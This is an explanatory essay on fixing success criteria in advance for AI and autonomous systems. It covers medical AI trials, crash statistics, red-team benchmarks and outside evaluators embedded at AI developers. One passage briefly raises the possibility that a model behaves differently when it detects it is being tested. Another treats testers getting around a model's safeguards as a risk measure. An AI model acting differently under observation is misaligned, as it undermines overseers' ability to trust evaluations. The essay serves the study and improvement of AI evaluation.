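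Suppose the roof leaks on 6 March and the warehouse has to close aisle 12. Amendment 1 would give that reason, confirm that nobody had calculated a success rate, and replace the remaining orders from that aisle. The change is sensible, but the claim can no longer cover aisle 12. If the warehouse keeps its glassware there, the test has also become easier, so the auditor should report how many glass orders remained in the test.

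### The IDx-DR trial

Medicine has long fixed success criteria in advance, and has already judged an autonomous AI system this way. IDx-DR examines photographs of the back of the eye for diabetic retinopathy, damage to the retina that can cause blindness, and gives a result without a doctor interpreting the images. In April 2018 it became the first autonomous diagnostic AI system that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had authorised in any field of medicine.

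*Pivotal trial of an autonomous AI-based diagnostic system* (Abràmoff, Lavin and colleagues, 2018) describes the trial behind that decision. The trial enrolled 900 people with diabetes and no previous diagnosis of retinopathy at ten primary care sites. Staff who had never photographed eyes got four hours' training and took two pictures of each eye. IDx-DR then reported that it had detected more than mild disease, that it had not, or that the pictures weren't good enough.

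On the same visit, certified photographers took more detailed images, which expert readers in Wisconsin graded without knowing IDx-DR's results. Their grades were the standard for judging the software. The two main measures were sensitivity, the share of people with the disease whom the system flags, and specificity, the share of people without it whom the system clears.

| | Sensitivity | Specificity |
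|---|---|---|
| Level the trial had to rule out | 75% | 77.5% |
| Target | 85% | 82.5% |
| Result | 87.2% | 90.7% |
| 95% confidence interval | 81.8% to 91.2% | 88.3% to 92.7% |

The statistical test in the IDx-DR trial's plan required evidence that sensitivity was above 75% and specificity above 77.5%. The thresholds people usually quote, 85% for sensitivity and 82.5% for specificity, were the performance the trial's designers assumed when they worked out how many patients they needed. The results were above both of these higher figures, but the lower end of the confidence interval for sensitivity was 81.8%. The trial therefore showed convincingly that IDx-DR catches more than 75% of cases, but not that it catches more than 85%.

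Abràmoff and colleagues report that both sets of figures were fixed beforehand, so this was not metric drift. But it is a good reason to register the exact test as well as the headline number.

IDx, the company that made the system, paid for the trial, so an outside contractor locked the software and held the results in escrow. The company had no access to either until the data were final, and nobody analysed the results early.

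The protocol also let the statistician, without seeing any of IDx-DR's results, switch partway through the trial to recruiting people with high blood sugar if too few people with the disease enrolled. Such patients could have distorted the specificity figure, so the plan included a correction, which raised specificity from 89.5% to 90.7%.

Missing results were harder to deal with. The protocol, *A Multicenter Study to Evaluate Performance of an Automated Device*, planned for 845 people after exclusions, but Abràmoff and colleagues could fully analyse only 819. Of the 892 people who completed the procedures, 40 had no usable grade from the expert readers. If IDx-DR had been wrong about all 40, its sensitivity would have been 80.7%, below the target but still high enough to pass the registered test.

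Another 33 people got no diagnosis from IDx-DR because of poor images, and ten of them had the disease. The system found 173 of 208 cases (83%) if those ten count as missed, or 183 (88%) if they count as caught. Counting them as caught is defensible because doctors should immediately retest or refer anyone who gets no result, according to a copy of the FDA's decision summary in Innolitics' *IDx-DR*. But the choice determines whether the figure is above or below 85%, so a registration should specify which count will be used.

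### IDx-DR in practice

Later studies look much worse at first. Riotto, Gasser and colleagues (2024), in *Accuracy of Autonomous Artificial Intelligence-Based Diabetic Retinopathy Screening in Real-Life Clinical Practice*, followed 1,350 patients at an eye hospital in Lausanne. IDx-DR could not grade the images from 209 patients. It graded 102 of the rest as having moderate or severe disease, but specialists agreed that the disease was more than mild in only four of those 102.

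However, the software's specificity was about the same as in the trial. IDx-DR correctly cleared 1,039 (91.4%) of the 1,137 patients without more than mild disease. Nearly every alarm was false because almost none of the patients screened at the hospital had the disease. The hospital used IDx-DR for follow-up visits by people who were not at high risk and in whom specialists had already found no retinopathy. In the trial, about a quarter of the patients had the disease, and 73% of the alarms were correct.

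IDx-DR missed no cases among the Lausanne patients it graded, but there were only four cases of more than mild disease, so this is weak evidence about its sensitivity. A clinic that mainly wants to avoid unnecessary referrals should register the share of alarms that are correct among its own patients as a success criterion, along with sensitivity and specificity.

Hunfeld, Tayar and colleagues (2026), in *Real-world performance of the AI diagnostic system IDx-DR*, report that the system gave a result for only 555 of 875 patients (63.4%) at a German diabetes hospital. In the trial, it gave a result for 96.1% of the people whom the expert readers could grade.

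The hospital had changed the operating conditions. In the trial, staff could retake poor pictures and use drops to widen the pupils, and about a quarter of the patients needed the drops. Hunfeld and colleagues allowed neither, because they wanted to imitate a busy clinic with no eye doctor. They also included children and people who already had eye disease, and took some pictures with a camera that the US authorisation doesn't cover. The results also depended on practice. On a medical student's first day, IDx-DR could not analyse 46.9% of the image sets, but by the fourth day it could analyse all of them.

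Among patients who got a result, IDx-DR overestimated the severity in 41.0% and underestimated it in 4.8%. These figures compare four grades of disease, whereas the trial's results were for a single yes-or-no question, so the two don't contradict each other. Overestimating is also the safer error for a screening tool. But a hospital that had read "87% sensitivity" and planned to work without eye drops would have greatly overestimated how many patients it could screen.

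The criteria for judging the software can affect the results as much as the patients do. *The Role of Artificial Intelligence in the Diagnosis and Management of Diabetic Retinopathy* describes a Dutch study in which IDx-DR's sensitivity was 91% under one set of grading criteria and 68% under another. Someone who chose between them after seeing the results could report that the system had either passed or failed an 85% threshold.

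Registration doesn't determine where to set the threshold. *The diagnostic accuracy of AI-assisted diabetic retinopathy screening in primary care* notes that no universally accepted minimum exists for this kind of screening. A company can register a threshold that is far too low and pass it honestly.

### Fixing the tests for future updates

A trial of locked software does not settle what should happen when the company improves the software. If every update needs a new trial, patients may have to wait years for a better version. But if no update needs one, the original trial soon provides little evidence about the software in use.

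When the FDA authorised IDx-DR, it required a protocol describing which changes could significantly affect safety or effectiveness. The company would have to return to the FDA before selling a version with such changes. Innolitics' *IDx-DR v2.3* describes a test of a later version on 850 participants from the original trial, which meant the company didn't have to recruit 900 new people. Reusing participants allows a fair comparison between versions, but a test set becomes less trustworthy as developers learn more about it.

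The FDA has since gone further with predetermined change control plans, which Congress authorised in December 2022. Under the FDA's December 2024 guidance, a company applying to sell an AI device can include a plan with three parts. The first describes the updates the company expects to make. The second explains how the company will collect data, retrain the software, and test and release each update, and states the score each update must reach. The third assesses the benefits and risks of the updates.

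If the FDA approves the plan along with the device, the company can release the updates it covers without a new application, as long as they meet the plan's criteria. Suppose the maker of an eye scanner wants to support a second camera. Its plan might require at least 85% sensitivity and 85% specificity on 1,000 new patients photographed with that camera. If an update reaches only 84% sensitivity, the company can't release it under the plan, however good the reasons for accepting 84% may seem by then.

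These plans are close to what a developer of self-driving cars or AI agents would need, because they fix the test while letting the system change. But they cover only changes the company could foresee, and the device's intended use has to stay the same. A company that wanted its eye scanner to detect glaucoma as well would need a new application.

### How well registration works

Medicine also provides evidence of what happens when people register their criteria and then ignore them. In *COMPare* (2019), Goldacre, Drysdale and colleagues took every trial that five leading medical journals published over six weeks in late 2015 and compared the outcomes in each paper with those in the trial's protocol or registry entry. All five journals had endorsed guidelines requiring papers to disclose and explain any change.

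Of the 67 trials, 58 (87%) had discrepancies serious enough for a letter to the journal, and the journals published only 23 of those letters. On average, papers correctly reported 76% of their registered primary outcomes and 55% of their secondary ones, and added about five outcomes without declaring them as new. This is called outcome switching. A robotaxi company does something similar if it promises fewer crashes and then reports fewer injuries instead.

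Some editors objected that registry entries can be incomplete and that researchers can have good reasons to change an outcome. Both points are fair, and the 87% figure doesn't mean that 58 trials reached false conclusions. But a paper should still disclose a changed outcome, even when there was a good reason for the change. COMPare is strong evidence that registration alone doesn't prevent switching, even at journals with rules against it. Registration is still worth having, because nobody could have found the discrepancies without the original entries.

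Psychologists have tried a stricter system called registered reports. Researchers submit their question and methods to a journal before they collect data. If the reviewers approve, the journal agrees to publish the study whatever the results, provided the researchers follow the plan. In *An Excess of Positive Results* (2021), Scheel, Schijen and Lakens compared 71 registered reports with 152 ordinary psychology papers. The results supported the first hypothesis in 44% of the registered reports and 96% of the ordinary papers.

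The gap is large, but registration may not have caused all of it. Registered reports also come with a promise of publication, whereas researchers often can't or don't publish ordinary studies that find nothing. This alone could produce the whole gap. Suppose 44 of every 100 ordinary studies support their hypothesis, and researchers publish all of these but only two of the other 56. Then 96% of the published studies would support their hypothesis, even if nobody had changed an outcome or an analysis.

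The two groups also tested different kinds of hypothesis. Of the registered reports, 41 were replications, which researchers often run because they doubt the original finding. Among the 30 that tested something new, half had positive results. Researchers may also choose the format when they expect a negative result, since they know they can publish it. To isolate the effect of registration, somebody would have to randomly choose which of a set of similar studies to register, and publish all of them.

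For autonomous systems, promising to publish the results is probably as important as registering the tests. A company could register ten tests, fail nine and announce only the tenth. The warehouse registration guards against this by allowing version 4.2 one attempt and committing the auditor to publish the result.

### What AI evaluation asks for now

In *Reproducibility*, Mason-Williams and Mason-Williams (2025) report that no AI research venue required preregistration, and that initiatives promoting it, such as workshops in 2020 and 2021, attracted few papers. But several recent proposals would bring AI's preregistration practices closer to medicine's.

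*STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) is a standard for reporting tests of whether an AI model could help people make chemical or biological weapons. Under this standard, a developer that concludes its model is safe enough must state what evidence would have changed that conclusion. For full credit, it must state whether it registered these criteria beforehand, either publicly or with a credible outside body. The developer can still change its interpretation later if it acknowledges the change.

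McCaslin and colleagues illustrate their proposal with a hypothetical developer that agrees before testing to raise its model's risk level if at least three of five things happen. These include the model beating the average expert on two or more benchmarks, the model raising novices' performance by 30 percentage points, and testers getting around its safeguards in 40% of attempts. The rule for combining the results is the most useful part, because a developer that publishes only five separate thresholds can still decide afterwards that the two its model crossed were the less important ones.

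Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025), in *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, checked the spring 2025 reports for OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro against the standard. None of the three reports stated concretely what results would have led to a different conclusion. Anthropic had published thresholds for individual tests, but not how it would combine them into an overall judgement. OpenAI had set indicative thresholds internally.

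STREAM didn't exist when the three companies wrote their reports, which were among the most detailed at the time. The scores are therefore evidence of what good practice looked like in early 2025, and developers may have improved since. The people who scored the reports had also helped write the standard, although they sent each company its assessment for comment.

Reed and colleagues also found that a test's answer format can change how two models compare. OpenAI gave its models a virology test in which they had to pick one correct answer, and both o3 and the older o1 scored 59%. The test's makers only later published their recommendation to use a harder version, in which a model has to identify every correct answer. On that version, o3 scored 44% and o1 scored 35%. Someone who wanted to argue that o3 was no more dangerous than o1 could now pick the first version. A developer that registers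 a test should therefore include the answer format.

A second proposal, *Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026), covers AI benchmarks in general. It combines a list of what evaluators should report with an online tool that gathers published results. Preregistration is on the list, but the tool has no field for it. Reuel and colleagues wanted to fill in the cards automatically from published material, so they leave decisions made before a test to separate registries.

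Their survey of about 102,000 results suggests that developers are far from meeting even simpler requirements. In 96.5% of cases, the report left out at least one basic setting needed to repeat the test. For 98.2% of the combinations of model and benchmark, only one organisation had reported a result. These figures don't measure preregistration, but missing settings would make it much less useful. If a developer registers a threshold and then doesn't report how it ran the model, nobody can check that it ran the test it promised.

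The strictest proposal, *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026), contains 33 guidelines for trials in which researchers randomly assign people to work with or without AI. Under these guidelines, researchers should register the protocol and analysis publicly, record any departure from them as it happens, and apply the same scoring rules to both groups. They shouldn't change a measure during the study, but if they have to, they should report the results under both versions.

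This last rule would have settled several disputes about readiness. The guidelines are recent, though, and nobody has tested whether following them leads to better studies.

### When systems change faster than tests

Developers can object that this is too slow for AI. The IDx-DR trial took about six months to enrol its patients, and a company might release two more models before a similar study of its language model finished. Criteria can also go out of date, as Anthropic argued when it dropped its early autonomy test.

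Some of this objection is about how long the test takes rather than about registration. Filling in the warehouse table might take a few days, and the criterion only has to last until the test is over. A benchmark run on an AI model can take hours, so the developer could register a criterion on Monday and have the result by Friday. But Mason-Williams and Mason-Williams cite a survey in which researchers associated registration with more stress and longer projects, though they still recommended it overall.

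People's needs also tend to change more slowly than the systems built to meet them. A warehouse operator needs the right item in the crate whichever version of the software is running. The Wisconsin readers graded the disease on a scale that was already decades old when IDx-DR arrived. A company that updates its robot every month could register one rule for all versions and set a date for reviewing it, much as a change control plan does for medical software.

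The objection is stronger for dangerous abilities, because evaluators may not know what to look for until they have seen the model. If a developer registered tests for five dangers and then found a sixth, ignoring it would be reckless. Reed and colleagues therefore suggest that developers register an indicative set of results that would signal a substantially higher risk, and openly revise their interpretation when they learn something new. This gives weaker protection than a binding threshold, since a developer could reinterpret any bad result as acceptable. But outsiders could see the original rule, the result and the revision, and judge whether the revision was justified.

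A developer could also promise that new evidence from testing can raise a model's risk level immediately, but can lower it only under a rule registered before the test. This would let the developer respond to surprises while preventing it from explaining away an unwelcome result.

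## How much evidence a fixed threshold needs

People can register a threshold and still disagree about whether a result met it, because a test only samples what the system will do. Suppose a contract requires "at least 90% success" and the buyer tests a robot on 100 tasks. A robot with a true success rate of 85% has about a 10% chance of completing 90 or more.

If the contract has no rule for uncertainty, the buyer and the company can each choose one after the test. The company can argue that its robot passes unless the result is significantly below 90%, which makes 85 successes enough. The buyer can argue that the test must show a true success rate above 90%, which takes 96. Someone who ignores chance will say 90. All three readings are reasonable, so a robot that scores 88 could pass or fail depending on who wins the argument.

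The buyer's rule uses a one-sided 95% lower confidence bound, which is roughly the lowest true success rate at which a result this good would still happen 5% of the time. The bound is 89.8% for 95 successes in 100, just short of the threshold, and 91.1% for 96.

### Choosing the number of trials

The buyer's rule protects her from bad robots, but with 100 trials it also rejects many good ones. A robot whose true success rate is 95% will succeed in 96 or more trials only about 44% of the time. This makes the test a poor one for both the company and the buyer. It also encourages metric drift, because engineers who rightly believe in their robot will look for another way to count successes.

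More trials help because the required score moves closer to 90% and luck matters less.

| Trials | Successes needed | Chance of passing if the true rate is 95% | Chance of passing if the true rate is 92% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 49 | 28% | 8% |
| 100 | 96 | 44% | 9% |
| 200 | 188 | 80% | 18% |
| 300 | 279 | 95% | 30% |

To choose the number of trials, the buyer needs the success rate she wants to rule out, the rate she expects from a good robot, and the risk she will accept of failing a good one. If she accepts a 20% risk, 200 trials are enough when she expects 95%, but she needs about 1,300 when she expects only 92%. The IDx-DR trial used the same method to set its number of patients.

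If 1,300 trials would cost too much, the buyer can lower the threshold or accept more risk, but she should do so before the test.

### When nothing goes wrong

For rare failures, the result is often zero, and it is tempting to conclude that the system doesn't fail. A simple calculation shows how much a clean record is worth. If a system fails independently with probability p on each run, the chance of no failures in n runs is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound on p is the value that makes this chance 5%:

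(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln(0.05), which is about −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so p is about 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three.

After 50 runs without a failure, the upper bound on the failure rate is about 6%, so the system could still be failing once in every 17 runs. After 3,000 runs without a failure, the bound is 0.1%. That may be good enough for a robot that makes ten deliveries a day, but a software agent that handles 10,000 requests a day could still fail on ten of them.

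If one run fails, the 3 in the rule becomes about 4.7, so a tester who wants a bound of 0.1% needs about 4,700 runs instead of 3,000. A company can therefore avoid about 1,700 runs by replacing the failed run or deciding it didn't count.

### Miles without a death

Kalra and Paddock (2016), in *Driving to safety*, applied this reasoning to self-driving cars. In 2013, US traffic crashes killed 1.09 people per 100 million miles driven. To show with 95% confidence that a fleet's death rate is no higher, its cars would have to drive about 3 / 0.0000000109 miles, or 275 million, without a single death. A fleet of 100 cars driving at 25 mph day and night would take 12.5 years to cover that distance.

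This is the minimum. Kalra and Paddock calculated that a fleet with 20% fewer deaths than human drivers would need to drive about 11 billion miles to have an 80% chance of showing that it is safer, which would take the same 100 cars 500 years. They concluded that developers could not prove this kind of safety by test driving before releasing the cars.

The required mileage also depends on the confidence level. Kalra and Paddock mention that the car industry sometimes uses 50% for vehicle components. At that level, the requirement falls from 275 million miles to about 64 million, so if a criterion specifies the death rate but not the confidence level, most of the required driving is still negotiable.

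*Automated Driving System Safety* (2020) objects that estimates in the billions of miles rely on a normal approximation, which is inaccurate when there are few crashes. This matters little for the estimate of 11 billion miles, because the fleet would have nearly 100 deaths over that distance, but it matters a lot for much safer cars. For a fleet with 80% fewer deaths than human drivers, Kalra and Paddock's formula gives about 177 million miles, which is less than even a fleet with no deaths would need. An exact calculation gives about 580 million miles.

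Fleets have since grown far beyond 100 cars. Waymo had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026. Clubic's *Waymo affirme avoir évité 841 blessures en 271 millions de miles parcourus* reports that Waymo drove about 50 million of those miles in three months, so it probably passed 275 million in July.

But those miles included at least one death. *Data: Waymo robotaxis in Phoenix crash less than humans* describes a crash in September 2025 in which a motorcyclist ran into the back of a Waymo car, fell into the road and died after another car hit him. Leaving this crash out would favour Waymo, even though its car seems to have done nothing wrong, because the human figure of 1.09 counts every death, whoever was at fault. With one death, the requirement rises to about 435 million miles. Clubic also reports that Waymo does not yet have enough miles to analyse fatal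 crashes separately.

Injuries are common enough that a reduction can be measured. Kalra and Paddock estimated that showing a 20% reduction would take 161 million miles of driving, and showing a larger one would take fewer. Waymo's reported 82% reduction is very unlikely to be due to chance.

Tesla owners had driven over 8 billion miles with Full Self-Driving by February 2026, according to Asianet Newsable's *Alphabet’s Waymo Breaches Fresh Milestone*. That distance would be enough for many of these calculations, but the owners were supervising the software.

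Waymo collected most of its evidence by running a public service after it had decided that the cars were ready, so Kalra and Paddock were right about the order of events. Its miles also cover many software releases, and the newest release could be better or worse than the average. The death rate for human driving can change while a fleet is driving. It fell from 1.73 per 100 million miles in 1994 to 1.09 in 2013, so a registered criterion should specify which year's rate the fleet has to match, or how the target will be updated.

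### Passing by chance

A 5% risk of passing a bad system applies to one test with one criterion. Suppose a robot is only just bad enough that it should fail, and the company measures it in five ways: punctuality, damage, wrong addresses, complaints and battery life. If the company can pick its criterion after seeing the results, the robot passes if any of the five comes out well by luck. For k independent criteria, each with a false pass rate of α, the chance of this is:

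1 − (1 − α)ᵏ

If five independent criteria each have a 5% chance of a false result, the chance of at least one false result is about 23%. With twenty criteria, it is 64%. Real criteria tend to overlap, because a robot that gets lost is also late and draws complaints, so the true figure is usually lower.

The simplest remedy is to name one main criterion in advance. The company can also divide the 5% equally among the five criteria, so that the robot has to pass one of them at the 1% level. The total risk then stays at or below 5% even if the criteria overlap.

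A buyer who requires the robot to pass all five criteria risks the opposite error, rejecting a good robot. If a good robot has an 80% chance of passing each criterion and the results are independent, it will pass all five only 33% of the time.

Repeated testing creates the same risk. If the company runs five separate tests and reports the first pass, a borderline robot again has about a 23% chance of passing. Checking one long test as the results come in is less harmful, because each check includes the earlier data, but five evenly spaced checks at the 5% level still give about a 13% chance of a false pass. If the company can extend the test for as long as it likes, a robot whose true rate is exactly at the threshold will eventually pass.

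The tester can check the results before the end if she plans the checks in advance and divides the allowed risk of a false pass among them. In the test of 200 trials against a 90% threshold, she could allow a 1% risk after 100 trials and 4% at the end. The robot would then pass early with at least 97 successes in 100, or at the end with at least 188 in 200. A robot with a true success rate of 95% has about a one in four chance of passing early. Here the early check doesn't raise the final pass mark, because a mark of 188 already carried only a 3.2% risk of a false pass.

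Stopping early because the robot is doing badly needs no share of the budget, since it can't produce a false pass.

### Hidden test sets

AI developers often test many versions of a system on the same set of tasks. Keeping the tasks secret stops the developer from training on them directly, but the scores still reveal information about them. Suppose a hidden test has 400 tasks and a developer submits 20 versions, all with a true success rate of 80%. Chance alone moves each score by about 2 percentage points. If these chance errors are independent, the best score will be nearly 84% on average. If the developer builds the next 20 versions from the top scorer, it will gradually fit its system to the quirks of those 400 tasks.

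The organisation that runs the test can limit this by allowing only a few submissions, or by reporting a score only when it beats the previous best by more than chance would explain. It can also hold back a second set of tasks and use it once, for the final decision. Reporting only "pass" or "fail" reveals less than an exact score, but a developer with unlimited attempts can still keep submitting until it passes by chance.

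If the only feedback is "fail," a developer can't tell whether its system or the answer key was wrong, so someone independent has to check disputed tasks.

### Clean results in AI safety tests

AI developers often red-team a model before releasing it, meaning that testers try to get harmful answers out of it. In *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, Kaur (2026) calculates what can be concluded if they find none. One common test, AdvBench, has 520 prompts. If a model answers all of them harmlessly, the 95% upper bound on its rate of harmful answers is 0.57%, or about one in 174.

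Whether this is useful depends on how rare the harm is. To keep the chance of wrongly clearing a model below 5%, a tester needs 299 prompts if the unacceptable harm rate is 1%, but 2,995 if it is 0.1%. A model with a harm rate of 0.1% would give no harmful answers on AdvBench 59% of the time. Of the eight test suites Kaur examined, seven had enough prompts for the 1% rate, but none had enough for the 0.1% rate.

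Kaur uses these figures to argue against people who dismiss safety benchmarks as worthless. A clean benchmark can be strong evidence about common harms, though it provides almost none about rare catastrophes. Suppose someone thinks a model's harm rate is equally likely to be 1% or 0.5%. After 520 clean answers, they should consider the lower rate nearly 14 times as likely as the higher one. If the two possible rates are 0.1% and 0.05% instead, the same result makes the lower rate only 1.3 times as likely.

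The calculations assume the prompts are independent, but developers often write many variations of the same prompt. A standard correction divides the number of prompts by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of prompts in each family of similar prompts and ρ is the correlation between their results. With families of ten and a correlation of 0.1, AdvBench's 520 prompts would count as about 274 independent prompts, which is no longer enough even for the 1% rate.

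Skilled testers can get more evidence from fewer attempts. Suppose an expert's campaign would break an unsafe model 90% of the time but an acceptable one only 10% of the time. If the campaign fails to break a model, the odds that the model is acceptable increase ninefold. These figures are invented, and a developer would have to measure the 90% on a model known to be unsafe. Even if the expert makes a hundred attempts, the campaign counts as one trial, because each attempt depends on the one before. Expert testing seems the most promising approach for rare harms, though both success rates are difficult to estimate.

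### The Discovery Certification Protocol

*Scores Alone Do Not Prove Discovery* (Ning, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) applies similar statistics to AI agents that do research. An agent that produces a good result after running experiments may have learned something from them, or the same model might have produced an equally good result without them.

Their Discovery Certification Protocol tests this by giving fresh agents the same model, starting information and budget as the first agent, along with any web pages it saw, but no new measurements. The result passes the main test, called Core, if no fresh agent matches it and the upper bound on the chance of a match is at most 5%. Ning and colleagues divided a total error budget of 5% among seven checks and gave this one 1%, which raised the minimum number of attempts from 59 to 90. They fixed the number at 96 in advance and kept the scores sealed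 until every agent had submitted its work.

In two audits on real data, one about yacht hulls and one about radar signals, the agent had to estimate how well 16 versions of a data analysis would perform. It was given two of the answers, measured eight and predicted the other six. None of the 96 fresh agents matched its score in either audit, which puts an upper bound of 4.68% on the chance that a fresh agent would match it, so both results passed Core.

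This result is less impressive than it sounds because the comparison favored the agent by design. The scored table included the eight measurements that the fresh agents were denied. On the yacht data, adding those measurements to a crude baseline raised its score from 0 to 0.30 without any predictions by the agent. The agent scored 0.77 and the best fresh agent 0.46, so the first agent's predictions did contribute.

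A second test, called Evidence, measures whether real feedback helps agents reach the result. On the yacht data, 9 of 30 agents with real measurements reached the target score, and none of the 30 without them did. On the radar data, 16 of 30 agents with real measurements reached it, and again none without them did. Both comparisons were inconclusive because the protocol required the 99% confidence interval for the difference to lie above 30 percentage points, and the lower ends were −8 and 9. Meeting that requirement would have taken about 23 successes among the 30 agents with real measurements, even with none among the others.

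Core is also strict. If each fresh agent has a 1% chance of matching a result, well within the 5% limit, the result will still fail 62% of the time because at least one of 96 agents will match it.

Ning and colleagues handled one rule change well. In a third audit, on images of beans, a fresh agent created an extra file where it shouldn't have, which made the audit incomplete under the original rules. They later decided the file was harmless and revised the rule, under which the result passed both tests. Because they had changed the rule after seeing scores, they reported both outcomes and labelled the passes exploratory. However, they ran all the audits themselves and issued no formal certificates.

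### Test conditions and real use

All these calculations assume that the test conditions resemble those in which people will use the system. If a delivery robot completes 3,000 runs on dry days without a failure, the 0.1% bound applies only to dry days. The robot could fail every time it rains, and another 3,000 dry runs would not reveal this.

Kaur found signs of such a gap in AI safety tests. On one measure of wording similarity, prompts in two common benchmarks scored 0.18 against one another but only 0.057 against about 9,000 real user queries. However, the queries came from ordinary users, while the benchmarks are meant to resemble attacks, and she knows of no large public collection of real attacks to compare them with. A model might also behave differently if it detects that it is being tested, and more prompts of the same kind would not fix that.

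Drawing test tasks at random from real use helps, as the warehouse's auditor did by picking from each night's orders. But such a sample covers only the conditions that occurred during the test. Waymo acknowledges that the cities in its safety data get no appreciable snow, so a city with snowy winters would need separate evidence, however many miles the cars had driven in Phoenix.

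## Independent judging, change records and re-scoring

A company can register a good criterion, run enough trials and still set the criterion aside when its system fails. This is less likely if someone else applies the criterion, or if outsiders can easily see that it has changed.

### The DARPA Grand Challenges

In 2004 DARPA, a US military research agency, offered $1 million for the fastest driverless vehicle to cover 142 miles of the Mojave Desert in under ten hours. Fifteen teams qualified. According to DARPA's *Grand Challenge 2004 Final Report* (2004), two withdrew, four got no further than the start area, and the best vehicle got stuck after 7.4 miles. DARPA kept to its requirement that a vehicle complete the course, so it awarded no prize, even to the team that went furthest.

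DARPA judged its own programme more leniently. In the same report it called the event a success, partly because more than 450 television news segments had raised interest in the field. Aims such as increasing the number of people working on driverless vehicles had no numerical targets, so almost any result would have met them, though DARPA's judgement may still be fair.

DARPA doubled the prize and held a second race in October 2005. This time five of the 23 vehicles completed the course. Stanford University's car won in 6 hours and 53 minutes. DARPA's *Report to Congress* (2006) counts four vehicles that finished within the ten-hour limit. The fifth, a truck called TerraMax, stopped overnight for the safety of the crew following it and finished the next day. *DARPA Grand Challenge (2005)* gives its driving time as 12 hours and 51 minutes, so it could not have won the prize.

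The 2005 course was also ten miles shorter than the 2004 course with the same time limit, so a vehicle had to average 13.2 mph instead of 14.2. The 2004 course climbed more and had sharp switchbacks near the start, where the best vehicle got stuck. But the 2005 course had far more curves, including over 50 turns of at least 90 degrees.

These differences are too small to explain the improvement. The four fastest vehicles averaged 17.5 mph or more, fast enough to cover 142 miles in just over eight hours. By DARPA's count, all but one of the 2005 vehicles went farther than the best vehicle had in 2004. But nobody ran the new vehicles on the old course, so we can't tell exactly how much of the gain came from the route.

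DARPA could easily keep its rule because it hadn't built any of the vehicles and lost little if the prize went unclaimed. When it wanted a harder test, it held it under a new name, the Urban Challenge of 2007, and left the earlier results unchanged.

### Assessors inside Anthropic and OpenAI

An AI developer that tests its own models has much more to lose from a bad result than an outside assessor does. In autumn 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI began letting outside assessors work inside their companies.

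Anthropic announced in October that it had given six people from METR, the organisation behind the time horizon measure, access similar to an employee's. *An update on independent evaluators* (Anthropic, 2026) explains that the company can't publish everything relevant to its safety work, so it wants outsiders to examine the evidence and report their conclusions. In November, OpenAI announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire.

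| Assessor | Access | Limits on what it can publish |
|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | About the same as Anthropic's own risk assessment staff, except for customer data, legally privileged information and model architecture | Anthropic has no veto but can require narrow redactions, which METR can publicly question |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Six people for four months, with selected models, training data and records | OpenAI can request redactions of confidential information, including evidence, but not just because a finding is unfavourable |
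| Transluce at OpenAI | Six weeks, with a handful of models and selected internal tests | OpenAI can request redactions, and Transluce can't publish results about models used only inside the company |

The terms of METR's access at Anthropic come from NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*. Anthropic gives other evaluators less favorable terms. For example, SecureBio, which reviews Anthropic's work on biological and chemical weapons, needs approval to publish.

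OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* also lets the company ask assessors to delay publication. A delay is reasonable if a report describes a security hole that OpenAI hasn't fixed, but it could keep a bad result from the public until after a model's release.

Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) objects that OpenAI approves the members of some teams and can choose which employees they speak to. OpenAI has a good reason to screen people who will see its secrets. Choosing the interviewees is harder to defend, because the teams may not get to speak to an employee who thinks a model has crossed a threshold. Apollo Research also can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently.

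The assessors do have some protection. In *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, Transluce promises to publish which access requests OpenAI declined and how this affected the conclusions. Transluce takes no payment from OpenAI, and an oversight committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will receive Transluce's full, unredacted findings. Apollo Research likewise says in *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) that its right to publicly explain the limits of its work is essential.

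None of this amounts to the employee-level access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, pledged in September, and Transluce itself says so. The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the agreements but points out that none of the four assessments covers whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments. This seems the most serious gap for keeping a criterion in force, because an assessor may learn a lot about a model's behaviour without finding out whether the company applied its own rule.

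A lack of time also limits what assessors can find. After a security incident at OpenAI in July, three outside researchers spent six days on site. Mother Jones reports that they had so much material to review that they left much of the analysis to AI agents, though the researchers said these agents had "significantly worse judgment" than human researchers.

### A disputed threshold at Anthropic

METR has already disagreed with Anthropic about whether a threshold had been crossed, in work it did under an earlier arrangement separate from the embedded team.

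One of Anthropic's thresholds for AI research is a doubling in the speed of AI progress. In August 2026, Anthropic reported publicly that AI had sped up its research considerably, though "not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares this with the private version of the report, which METR had read. In the private version, Anthropic's central estimate was just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but considered it plausible that the true figure was above two. METR calculated from private figures that one leading indicator implied an acceleration of 1.97.

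METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that catastrophic risks from its models were low in July, but considers it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, made the stronger claim that the threshold "has already been crossed" (quoted by thezvi in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*).

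"Not yet by a factor of 2" is accurate if the true figure was 1.97, but readers could easily have imagined 1.3. Nobody can measure the speed of research to two decimal places. METR's later estimate was also about two, with a range from roughly 1.3 to 3. With that much uncertainty, a company fails if it must show it is below the threshold, but passes if it is presumed to be below until somebody proves otherwise. Anthropic's 2024 policy put the burden of proof on the company, so an estimate just under two would hardly have been enough.

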